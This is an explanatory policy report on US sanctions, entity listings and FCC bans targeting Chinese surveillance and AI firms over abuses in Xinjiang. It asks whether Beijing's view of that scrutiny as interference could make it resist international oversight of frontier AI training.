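# Sanctions on Chinese surveillance firms and Beijing's view of outside scrutiny as interference

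## Background: surveillance in Xinjiang, US sanctions and the question about frontier AI

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced it was adding 28 Chinese entities to its Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom firms may not send controlled US goods and technology without a licence. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, and eight were technology companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), linked all 28 to "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims. Beijing said the next day that the listing interfered in China's internal affairs.

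The two governments have traded these charges ever since. In October 2026, after Washington put several more Chinese companies on a list concerning forced labour in Xinjiang, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson again told the United States to stop interfering, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop interfering in internal affairs* (2026). A newer question is whether states could check on one another's development of the most powerful AI systems. If Beijing has come to expect that outsiders who look closely at Chinese AI will use what they find to punish China for how it polices its own people, it would have a reason to keep them away from its AI laboratories that has little to do with the laboratories themselves. Whether Beijing reasons this way is much harder to establish than the facts of the sanctions dispute.

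### Xinjiang and the campaign that began in 2014

Xinjiang covers a sixth of China's territory and has about 26 million people. The Uyghurs, who are mostly Sunni Muslims, made up over three quarters of the population in 1953 and make up about 45 per cent today. The share of Han Chinese, the national majority, has risen from 7 per cent to about 42 per cent, largely through migration that government incentives encouraged. Other predominantly Muslim groups in the region include Kazakhs, Kyrgyz, Hui and Tajiks. These figures come from an assessment by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), based on Chinese laws and statistics, satellite images, leaked documents and 40 interviews, 26 of them with people who said they had been detainees or staff in facilities in the region.

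Beijing justifies its policies by pointing to the violence that preceded them. Riots broke out in the regional capital, Urumqi, in July 2009. Attacks in cities outside Xinjiang killed scores of people, and reports of Uyghur fighters in armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria worried other governments as well as China's. In May 2014 the Chinese government launched what it called a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it tied to religious extremism and separatism. It reported in March 2019 that the authorities had since arrested 12,995 terrorists and punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities.

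Critics object most to the breadth of Xinjiang's rules on extremism, which cover far more than violence. The rules list "irregular beards" and refusing radio and television among the signs of extremism. OHCHR complains that many of these signs are matters of ordinary religious practice or personal taste, and that officials have wide discretion over what to do with anyone who shows them.

From April 2017 officials sent large numbers of people to what the government calls vocational education and training centres and most outside critics call camps. Regional regulations did not explicitly authorise the centres until October 2018. Former detainees told OHCHR that they had no choice about going, saw no lawyer and did not know when they would leave. Most stayed between two and 18 months. Some said they were sent there because they had travelled abroad or downloaded WhatsApp.

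Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people passed through the centres, and Beijing has said it cannot give a number because people are "continuously coming and going". A UN committee noted in 2018 that estimates ranged from tens of thousands to over a million. *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the total above one million, and Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019) put it above 1.5 million. OHCHR would not confirm any total, but it concluded that the centres had held a substantial proportion of the region's Muslim minorities between 2017 and 2019, that the detention was arbitrary, and that it may amount to crimes against humanity.

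The figures for the ordinary courts are firmer because they come from Xinjiang prosecutors' own reports. In 2016, courts there sentenced 8,136 people to more than five years in prison, life imprisonment or death. In 2017, they sentenced 86,655 people to such terms. The reports do not show how many of these cases concerned terrorism or extremism.

### Cameras, checkpoints and a police database

The campaign treated many everyday habits as warning signs. To watch for them, police in Xinjiang had street cameras, some with face recognition, along with iris scans, checkpoints and access to people's phones and financial histories. According to a leaked speech attributed to the minister for public security, there were also 7,629 "convenience police stations", small posts spread through towns and villages. National law also requires telecommunications and internet companies to monitor content and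 help the police with decryption.

The information flows into a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app that officials use to connect to it and reverse engineered the app between January 2018 and February 2019. According to Human Rights Watch, the platform combines data about individuals and flags some of them to officials as potential threats; police then follow up, and some of those flagged end up in the centres or other facilities. Leaked police material suggests that downloading Islamic texts or having contact with somebody abroad could be enough to get a person flagged.

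Private companies supplied much of the equipment. CSIS collected press reports about the firms on the 2019 list. According to these reports, iFlytek sold voice-recognition technology to Xinjiang police bureaus, and Hikvision and Dahua built a face-recognition system designed to identify ethnic minorities, which they began to phase out in 2018. These allegations are secondhand, and some tie a company to Xinjiang more closely than others. For SenseTime, CSIS mentioned software for a national surveillance system and smart glasses for police officers, but did not say that either was used in Xinjiang.

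People also did much of the surveillance. By the government's count, some 1.1 million officials have paired up with 1.6 million local people since 2016 under "ethnic unity" programmes, which Beijing presents as community development. Many of the officials stay in families' homes for days at a time. A woman whose husband was in a centre told OHCHR that with these visitors in the house there was "surveillance all day long". The AI systems that American sanctions single out were therefore one part of a larger apparatus, some of which needed no imported technology.

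The app is the strongest single piece of evidence, because Human Rights Watch could examine how it worked instead of relying on descriptions. Much of the rest comes from leaks. Beijing has dismissed one set, the China Cables, as fabrication. OHCHR judged a number of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, but never used one as the sole basis for a finding, and it wrote that the material "suggests" a pattern of invasive surveillance. Procurement records have since become an important third source. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used government and corporate records to trace what the authorities had bought, and from whom, in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found the same surveillance architecture in all four regions. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the number of procurement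 records behind the report at more than 300,000. Purchase records cannot show how officers used the equipment, but they are harder to dismiss than testimony because they come from the state itself.

### How Beijing describes the same events

Beijing at first denied that the camps existed, as Radio Free Asia noted, and in 2019 began to describe them as boarding schools. The fullest version of its position is the State Council Information Office's white paper *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019). The white paper says that separatists, extremists and terrorists carried out several thousand attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and the end of 2016, and that the state responded by punishing a small number of serious offenders and educating the rest. It describes the trainees as people involved in minor offences, people whom prosecutors had let off because they confessed and agreed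 to training, and former prisoners whom the authorities still considered dangerous. It says they studied Chinese, the law and a trade such as hairdressing or garment making, and took courses in "deradicalization". It denies that any of this limited their personal freedom.

The denial is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same document, which describe the training as residential and say that courts order former prisoners into the centres. OHCHR stressed this point, adding that someone who must choose between a centre and prosecution has not really volunteered. Beijing said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated, but OHCHR could neither confirm nor refute that the centres had closed. More recent official accounts focus on prosperity. *Xinjiang in its most prosperous period ever* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, summarises a new white paper that describes the region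 as enjoying the best period of development in its history.

Beijing has said less about the technology. At the briefing of 8 October 2019, a reporter asked whether China understood why the use of surveillance technology against Muslim minorities caused such concern abroad. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2019*, Geng objects to the phrase "reeducation camps" and then defends China's measures as preventive ones that had nothing to do with human rights or religion. Geng did not mention cameras, databases or AI. The answer defended Beijing's right to run Xinjiang as it sees fit, and it is poor evidence of any particular sensitivity about AI.

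### The terms of the dispute

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List. A listing restricts what a firm or agency can obtain, but it does not freeze the firm's money or by itself stop anyone from buying its products. For the 28 entities listed in 2019, BIS set a presumption that it would refuse licences for most items. The restriction also covers US goods that a company in a third country might pass on. CSIS expected the loss of American processing chips to hurt some of the companies, at least in the short term. It also noted that Washington had never before explicitly treated human rights as a foreign policy interest that could justify a listing.

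Xinjiang-related sanctions include entity listings, asset freezes, import bans and visa bans. The State Department announced visa restrictions on Chinese officials the day after the 2019 entity listing.

Non-interference is the principle that states must not intervene in matters within another state's jurisdiction. Beijing applies it more widely than international courts do. Geng called Xinjiang "purely China's internal affairs". On that view, a foreign government breached the principle by penalising Chinese companies over events there, even though the penalty only limited exports from its own country.

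Domestic AI governance means how China regulates AI at home, through content rules and the registration of models, and how it uses AI there for policing and surveillance. Frontier training means developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, which takes very large computing resources. A camera network that matches faces to identity photographs performs one narrow task, so it is not a frontier model. The surveillance described in the 2019 listing was largely of this kind.

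Oversight is any arrangement that lets outsiders check how AI is developed, from reporting to inspection. Verification is the part of oversight that tests whether a state keeps to agreed rules. For example, an oversight arrangement might require a laboratory to tell a foreign or international body that it has begun a large training run. Verification would involve comparing the laboratory's statement with a data centre's records to see whether the run stayed under an agreed limit.

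### The channel hypothesis

The channel hypothesis is the claim that Beijing resists oversight of frontier training because it expects others to use the findings against its domestic AI governance. Oversight, on this view, would be a channel through which scrutiny of AI laboratories turns into scrutiny of the police. The claim has four links:

Link 1: Beijing regards the sanctions as interference in its internal affairs.

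Link 2: Beijing has learned that information about its domestic use of AI becomes grounds for sanctions.

Link 3: Oversight of frontier training would produce information of that kind.

Link 4: Beijing resists such oversight for that reason.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The links are examined in the later sections and need different kinds of evidence. Official statements largely settle the first, though their wording leaves some doubt about what bothers Beijing most. In the October 2026 remarks that Xinhua reported, the spokesperson accused Washington of both interfering and trying to contain China's development. A government worried mainly about containment might distrust foreign inspectors even if nobody had ever raised human rights.

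The second link depends on whether Beijing concluded that information about surveillance leads to sanctions. Human Rights Watch published its analysis of the police app in May 2019 and the listing followed in October, but that sequence of events in Washington is not evidence of what officials in Beijing concluded. The evidence in the C4ADS report is mixed. If the Chinese authorities had drawn this lesson, they would probably guard their purchasing records closely, yet Kondi could still build a large dataset from such records in 2026, though some may have got out before any tightening. Kondi also found that the procurement networks are designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls, which suggests that the authorities did draw the lesson.

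The third link raises a technical question about what inspectors would see. Inspectors who only count chips in a data centre would probably learn nothing about policing in Xinjiang, but those with access to training data or customer lists might learn quite a lot.

The fourth link contains two claims, that Beijing resists oversight and that it does so out of this particular fear. The second is harder to show because other motives would produce the same behaviour. One of them was already visible in 2019. Months before the Xinjiang listing, Washington put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List on national security grounds, then added five organisations that led China's work on high-performance computing. Even without the surveillance in Xinjiang, Beijing could want to hide the scale of its computing power for fear of more listings like those.

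## How evidence of surveillance leads to an entity listing

The second link of the channel hypothesis depends on how Washington turns information about surveillance into a penalty. Outsiders can see only what researchers publish and which entities BIS lists. A committee of officials from several departments decides whom to list, and BIS publishes the committee's conclusions without the facts behind them.

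### The evidence

*China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch's 2019 analysis of the police app, is the fullest public account of Xinjiang's police database. Human Rights Watch brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app. It never logged in or connected to the police servers because it had no username or password. Instead, it rebuilt some of the app's screens, read the source code for others, and showed the screenshots to someone familiar with the app, who recognised it.

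Officials use the app to enter personal data, report anything they find suspicious, and carry out investigations that the database assigns to them. For example, when a driver stops for petrol, equipment at the station reads the number plate, and the driver has to swipe an identity card. If the car belongs to someone else, the database alerts an officer, who looks into it, picks a reason from a menu (such as a relative having lent the car) and records whether the case needs further investigation. Officers get similar alerts about phones that have disappeared from the network, households that use a lot of electricity, and people who have been abroad "too long". The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, most of them foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp.

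Most of these triggers are unrelated to religion or ethnicity, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the authorities probably collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. It also found the technology cruder than the authorities had advertised. Much of the system appeared to follow simple "if this, then that" rules, and Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central database used anything more advanced. The best-documented system behind the sanctions may therefore rely more on exhaustive record-keeping than on AI.

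Procurement notices showed that it had been supplied by a Xinjiang company wholly owned by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor. Another CETC subsidiary, in Hebei province, had developed the app. In March 2016, CETC had announced that it had a government contract to collate information about citizens' everyday behaviour and use it to predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of CETC and the Hebei company but had received no reply when it published. Researchers have since used such notices on a far larger scale, most recently in the C4ADS study of 2026.

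Traces of a company's software in a police system can be misleading evidence. The app contained login code from Face++, Megvii's face-recognition brand, but Human Rights Watch established that the code did not work, and Megvii said it had no relationship with the police database. BIS still added Megvii to the Entity List five months after the analysis was published. It may well have had other evidence against the company, but it did not publish any.

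The app had shown what officers were supposed to do about an alert, and leaked documents gave some idea of what happened to the people flagged. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of Chinese government papers it had received through Uyghurs in exile. According to one of them, a June 2017 bulletin about the police database, the database flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the training centres and put 706 in criminal detention.

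Evidence about software that recognises ethnicity came later still, in December 2020, when IPVM, an American trade publication on video surveillance, found a 2018 test report on Huawei's website. Huawei had tested Megvii's face-recognition software on its equipment, and one of the functions that passed was a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in practice. The following month IPVM reported on several Chinese patent applications, including one from Huawei that listed "Han" and "Uyghur" among the attributes a system could identify in images of pedestrians. Neither the test nor the patent applications show that any police force used the software. The test is evidence that the function worked, but a patent application is weaker evidence because companies file many patents they never use.

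Washington had already listed both companies by then. Of the material described here, only the app analysis and the procurement notices were public before October 2019, so the leaks and patents cannot explain the first listings. They may have strengthened support for the later ones.

Human Rights Watch openly called on governments to respond to its findings with visa bans and asset freezes against the responsible officials, and with export controls to keep abusive technology from the Chinese government. Because the same report contained research on Chinese policing and a request for sanctions, readers in Beijing had good reason to connect the two.

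### The committee and its standard

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to list an entity. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury. Commerce chairs the committee. Any member agency can propose a listing, and the committee normally has to vote within 30 days. It can add an entity by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change a listing. An agency that disagrees with a decision can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the president.

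*§ 744.11 License requirements*, a section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's US export regulations, sets the legal test. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an entity has taken part, is taking part, or poses a significant risk of taking part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and the committee does not have to show that a company broke any law. A description of what a product can do, together with a list of the police forces that bought it, could be enough.

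Human rights were a late addition to the text of this section. Its five examples of harmful activity, such as supporting terrorism or supplying certain weapons, do not include surveillance, so in 2019 BIS relied on the general phrase "foreign policy interests". Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS listed in 2020 over forced labour, challenged its listing and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends EAR to Include Human Rights Protection* (2023), the authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which names the protection of human rights as one purpose of export controls.

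In March 2023 BIS amended the regulation to state that "foreign policy interests" include protecting human rights throughout the world. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) called this its "longstanding position", which overstated the age of a practice that, by CSIS's account, Washington first adopted openly in October 2019. The legal basis is now fairly secure, so a Chinese company seeking removal from the list is unlikely to succeed by arguing that human rights fall outside the Commerce Department's authority.

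One of the five examples in the regulation concerns end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that American goods are being put to the declared use. A company that refuses a visit or lies to the officials can be put on the Entity List. So can some companies whose government persistently fails to arrange visits, even if the companies did not obstruct them. The Chinese government therefore risks having companies listed if it keeps American inspectors out, although letting them in may also produce evidence for a listing.

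The company has no formal part in the decision. Congress exempted these rules from the usual requirement of advance notice and public comment, and the published procedure lets a listed company ask for removal but does not provide for a hearing before listing. When BIS listed the camera maker Uniview in December 2024, the company complained that no US agency had ever involved it in an investigation or evidence gathering, according to Yicai's *US Decision to Blacklist Uniview Is Groundless, Chinese Video Surveillance Firm Says*. The complaint suggests that a Chinese company and its government may learn of the case against the company only after the decision, and only in a sentence or two, though it does not show that BIS was wrong about Uniview.

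### What a listing does

In the October 2019 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for every item "subject to" US export regulations, a category that extends well beyond weapons and advanced chips to many ordinary American products. The requirement applies whether the listed entity is the buyer, an intermediary recipient, the final recipient or the end user, and it also covers transfers inside China. Exceptions that normally let some goods through without a licence do not apply.

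A licence requirement falls short of a ban because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant licences. For the 28 entities listed in 2019, it promised to consider applications case by case for a narrow group of items, such as explosives-detection equipment and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents, and to presume denial for everything else. In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, BIS added items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease to the group reviewed case by case. It extended the change to the police bureaus and camera makers already on the list, so a hospital supplier could in principle get a licence to sell virus tests to the Urumqi police.

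American-made components remain under US control wherever they are. A chip made in an Asian factory may also need a US licence if the factory relies on particular American technology, but for listed entities this depends on a footnote beside the entity's name. Different footnotes cover different foreign-made goods. BIS published the October 2019 entries without such a footnote, but it can add one later. Two firms on the same list may therefore face quite different restrictions, which can be determined only by reading each entry.

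A listed entity can ask to be removed by writing to the committee's chair with supporting information, but getting off the list is hard. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may remove an entity that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours, which seems low for a company that must rebut evidence it has not seen. All the member agencies must agree to a removal, and their decision cannot be appealed within the Commerce Department. In July 2021, BIS removed a German maintenance company at the company's request, less than seven months after listing it.

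The voting rules make a listing easier to impose than to undo. Three of the four agencies can list a supplier if a report on police technology persuades them. If later evidence convinces the same three that the supplier has changed, it still stays on the list unless the fourth agrees or is overruled at a higher level. A government that expected outsiders to find damaging information about its companies would have reason to worry about these rules.

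### Who went on the list, and why

The October 2019 rule divided its 28 entities into two groups. The committee judged that the Xinjiang regional public security bureau, 18 of its municipal and county bureaus and the Xinjiang Police College were "engaging in" the abuses, and that the eight companies were "enabling" them. BIS gave the same one-sentence reason for all 28 and did not say which of each company's products had gone to which police force.

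The addresses in the entries are weak evidence of each company's ties to Xinjiang, since a company can sell to the police there without a local office. BIS listed offices in Xinjiang for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin, but gave addresses only in Beijing, Hefei or Shanghai for SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu. This difference fits the press reports that CSIS collected, which tied some of the eight to Xinjiang much more closely than others. The firms best known for AI are mostly among the four without a Xinjiang address, whose connection is harder for an outsider to check.

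Four more rules followed in less than two years. The table gives the date each appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

| Rule | Xinjiang-related entities added | What BIS accused them of |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, 9 October 2019 | 28 | 20 police bodies engaging in repression, 8 technology firms enabling it |
| BIS, 5 June 2020 | 9 | 7 technology firms enabling repression; a police forensic institute and a textile firm engaging in it |
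| BIS, 22 July 2020 | 11 | 9 firms using forced labour, 2 genetics firms analysing minorities' DNA |
| BIS, 24 June 2021 | 5 | Taking part in or using forced labour |
| BIS, 12 July 2021 | 14 | Enabling repression and high-technology surveillance |

That makes 67 Xinjiang-related entities listed in this period. Based on the descriptions in the rules, 29 of them supplied technology for the campaign and 21 were police bodies. Most of the rest were manufacturers accused of using forced labour to make goods ranging from clothing and hair accessories to material for solar panels. Fewer than half of the listings therefore penalised the sale of surveillance technology, and fewer still involved AI. The AI-related listings included CloudWalk and Intellifusion, two face-recognition firms that BIS listed in June 2020.

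The July 2021 rule contains the clearest match between published evidence and a listing. One of the 14 entities was Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi Information Technology, apparently the same CETC subsidiary that Human Rights Watch had found in the procurement notices for the police database. It was listed more than two years after the Human Rights Watch report came out. It was not in the first round in October 2019, though the database's supplier would have been an obvious choice if US agencies had been picking targets straight from the report. The agencies may have been working from other information, or perhaps nobody proposed the company until later. Either way, evidence published by an outside group does not lead to a listing quickly or automatically.

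Later rules were less tied to Xinjiang. In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) listed the drone maker DJI and three other Chinese entities for enabling "wide-scale human rights abuses within China" through genetic collection or high-technology surveillance, or for helping to export equipment to repressive governments. In March 2023 it issued two rules listing Chinese entities on human-rights grounds. The first covered six entities in China and Burma, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity List* (2023). The second named five electronics companies in Urumqi and several smaller places in Xinjiang (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Reuters identified four of the five as Hikvision subsidiaries, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

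In *Additions to the Entity List*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) listed Uniview and a second Chinese company, Beijing Zhongdun Security Technology. It accused Uniview of enabling surveillance of "the general population" as well as of Uyghurs and other minorities. It accused Beijing Zhongdun of selling products and services that enabled China's "public security establishment" to violate human rights, without mentioning Xinjiang or minorities. This ground is much wider than the one BIS used in 2019, which concerned Xinjiang, a single region that a company could at least try to stay out of. Selling to the police is normal business for Chinese AI companies, and the new wording would allow BIS to list a supplier in any province.

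The same rule is evidence that Washington does not use the human-rights ground only against China. BIS also listed two Russian companies, NtechLab and Tevian, whose face-recognition software the Russian government used to track peaceful protesters, as well as suppliers of the Burmese military. No other country has had anywhere near 67 entities listed over the treatment of one region's people. But by 2024 a government's surveillance of its own citizens had become a general reason for an American listing. That matters more to a country considering what inspectors might find than a reason limited to Xinjiang would.

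### Human rights and military grounds

Washington also lists Chinese entities for reasons other than human rights, and the rules usually show which reason applies. BIS cites US "foreign policy interests" for human rights listings and normally adds national security for military ones. On 5 June 2020, the day the nine Xinjiang-related entities appeared in the Federal Register, a separate rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) listed Harbin Engineering University for trying to acquire American items for the Chinese military.

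Other rules combined both kinds of case. The December 2020 rule that listed DJI over surveillance also listed the chipmaker SMIC. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds 77 Companies and Individuals to the Entity List* (2020), BIS cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian technology to military use, and evidence of SMIC's dealings with military companies. In July 2021 the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Adds 34 Entities to the Entity List* announced the 14 Xinjiang-related listings alongside others over Chinese military modernisation and illicit trade with Iran and Russia.

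One company, Suzhou Keda, fell into both categories. BIS listed it in July 2021 as one of the 14, on human-rights grounds related to Xinjiang. BIS kept the usual exemptions for medical and detection equipment for the other 13, but applied a presumption of denial to every item for Suzhou Keda because the company also had a relationship with military end users.

Washington often announces both kinds of listing together, which makes it harder to tell which kind Beijing fears when it is secretive about AI. Chinese officials may see them as a single policy.

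### Subsidiaries and resellers

A weakness of the list is that a listing traditionally covered only the named company, not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS therefore had to find and list each subsidiary separately, as it did with the five Xinjiang companies in March 2023. It had also done this in June 2020, when it listed both the telecommunications group FiberHome and a subsidiary in Nanjing.

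In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least half, directly or through other companies. If one listed company holds 30 per cent of a joint venture and another holds 25 per cent, the joint venture is subject to the same licence requirements as if BIS had listed it by name. If they hold 49 per cent between them, the rule does not apply, although an exporter ought to treat so large a stake as a warning sign.

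The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Beijing. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

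For example, suppose a listed camera maker wants 10,000 ordinary processors made in the United States, of a kind that most Chinese companies can import without a licence.

If the camera maker places the order itself, the American exporter must apply for a licence, and BIS will presume that the application should be denied. This applies even if the processors are for traffic cameras in Shanghai rather than checkpoints in Xinjiang, because the restriction covers the company regardless of how it plans to use the goods.

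The order might instead come from a factory that is 80 per cent owned by the camera maker and will use the processors in its own products. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the exporter does not need a licence just because of who owns the factory. It does need one if BIS has listed the factory by name, or if the factory will pass the processors to its parent, because the parent would then be the end user. BIS can also notify an exporter that a particular buyer is acting as a front for a listed company. If the rule returns in January 2027, the 80 per cent stake will mean that the exporter needs the same licence to supply the factory as to supply its parent.

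The third possible buyer is an independent trading company in Shenzhen that is not on the list. If it is buying on the camera maker's behalf, the exporter needs a licence, since the camera maker is still the end user. If it is buying for stock, the export itself may not need a licence. But if the trading company then sells the processors to the camera maker six months later, that transfer within China also needs a US licence. The American exporter may never hear about the second sale. The Affiliates Rule would not cover the trading company, since the camera maker owns no part of it.

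In the last case the law is strict, but it is hard to find out what happened. Somebody has to discover that the processors ended up in the listed company's cameras, perhaps from a purchase record, a customs declaration or a camera that a researcher has taken apart. Washington therefore still needs information about Chinese supply chains after it has listed a company, so that it can enforce the listing. An inspector who recorded where a data centre's chips came from would be collecting such information, even if the inspection did not concern human rights.

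### Language models in censorship and policing

Since the 2019 listing, researchers have turned to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can read and sort more text than any team of human censors could. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, which a security researcher had found in an unprotected online database. Someone in China had assembled it so that a language model could flag sensitive writing, including complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from business owners. It was not clear who had built the dataset, though its reference to "public opinion work" suggested a government purpose.

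OpenAI had a different kind of evidence, because it could see what people asked its models to do. In October 2025 it reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The request does not show that anybody built the system, but the proposed system closely resembles the older police database.

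*The Party's AI* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, was the widest survey. It described the use of AI in online censorship, policing and the courts, and efforts to develop language models that could monitor what people write in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. Such models would tie surveillance to frontier AI training much more closely than face-recognition cameras do. A general-purpose model that can write code and answer medical questions can also search private messages for signs of dissent, so its developer may not need to build a separate product for the police.

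None of these reports appears to have led to an entity listing so far. BIS listed the language-model developer Zhipu in January 2025 over military modernisation, not censorship or policing. The trade truce may partly explain the lack of listings, since the US government has already suspended one set of restrictions to preserve the truce and has some reason to hold back on others. The evidence is also weaker than it was for Xinjiang's cameras, because it seldom connects a named company's model to a particular police force. If researchers found that connection, BIS could use the ground on which it listed Beijing Zhongdun without changing the regulations.

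## Other sanctions, and what the measures changed

An entity listing limits what a company can buy. Washington and its allies have also frozen officials' assets, barred Americans from buying shares in surveillance companies, blocked goods from Xinjiang and closed much of the American market to Chinese cameras. Some of these measures cite abuses in Xinjiang, and others cite US security. This difference matters for the channel hypothesis because Washington could have acted against cameras that might spy on Americans even if nobody had learned how police in Xinjiang use them.

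### Assets, shares and imports

In July 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party secretary of Xinjiang, along with three other current or former officials and the regional public security bureau. The Treasury used the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets foreigners involved in serious human rights abuses or corruption. The sanctions freeze any assets the targets hold in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them or with companies in which they own at least half. Three weeks later the Treasury added the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state paramilitary organisation that runs farms, factories and towns. The officials probably lost little, since they are unlikely to have kept much money in American banks. The Corps had more to lose because it grew a large share of China's cotton.

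On 22 March 2021 the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States announced sanctions together. The EU, Britain and Canada each listed four Xinjiang officials and the Corps's police bureau, and the United States added the two of those officials it had not already listed. These were the EU's first sanctions on China over human rights since its 1989 arms embargo. Beijing retaliated the same day, although none of the measures targeted a technology company.

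An executive order of June 2021 bars Americans from investing in the publicly traded securities of named companies in China's defence and surveillance technology sectors. Hikvision was on the first list. The Treasury added SenseTime on 10 December 2021, as the company was about to price its shares for a Hong Kong listing. The Treasury said SenseTime's face-recognition software could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime denied the accusations, postponed the sale, then relaunched it without American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Within a week of naming SenseTime, the Treasury had added eight more companies, including Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu.

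Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, US customs officers presume that imported goods were made with forced labour if they were made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a list kept under the act. To get the goods released, an importer must rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence. Washington added companies to this list in October 2026, prompting the latest Chinese complaint about interference.

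The act complicates the second link of the channel hypothesis, that Beijing has learned to associate disclosure with punishment. Under the act, if a supplier refuses to open its records, the presumption stands and its customer loses the shipment. Secrecy therefore doesn't help an exporter of cotton or solar-panel material, though it can protect a company from an entity listing for a while.

### The American market for cameras

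The measures that did most to push Hikvision and Dahua out of the United States began before the first Xinjiang listing. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act that Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018 bars federal agencies from buying video and telecommunications equipment from Hikvision, Dahua, Hytera, Huawei and ZTE. Since 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use this equipment. Hikvision complained in a letter to its partners that the government had no evidence for the decision.

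The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), then extended the restrictions to private buyers. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before sale in the United States. In March 2021 the FCC put equipment from the same five companies on its Covered List of products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, and in November 2022 it stopped authorising new equipment on the list.

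The ban on new models covered all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, it covered equipment only when used for public safety, government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. In theory, Hikvision could still launch a new camera for businesses such as bakeries, but it first needed the FCC to approve a plan for keeping its products out of the banned uses. The FCC approved no such plans while the courts considered what counted as critical infrastructure, so the ban was much broader in practice than its terms required. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure was "unjustifiably broad".

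Models authorised before the ban stayed on sale. On 26 June 2026, the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) barred the import and marketing of this older equipment, though customers can keep using what they have. For the three companies with use-based restrictions, the prohibition again covers only the forbidden uses, and the FCC suspended the part about critical infrastructure until it had a new definition of that term.

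Small American dealers bore some of the cost. One told the FCC that it held $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and that all of its annual revenue came from Hikvision. Another had $500,000 of inventory and depended on Hikvision for 30 per cent of its revenue. The FCC replied that such losses did not outweigh the security risk, and it refused to exempt spare parts. Deng (2026) reported in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* that Hikvision, which had already gone to court in December 2025 over the rules behind the ban, called the decision "politically motivated".

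A month later the FCC adopted its new definition of critical infrastructure and extended the restrictions to components. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (FCC, 2026) bars authorisation of another manufacturer's device if it contains "logic-bearing" hardware from a company on the Covered List and the FCC would have refused the same device from that company. The component rules took effect on 13 October. Nine days later the FCC blocked a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they used surveillance chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026). A Chinese company can therefore no longer count on reaching American customers by selling its chips to an unlisted brand.

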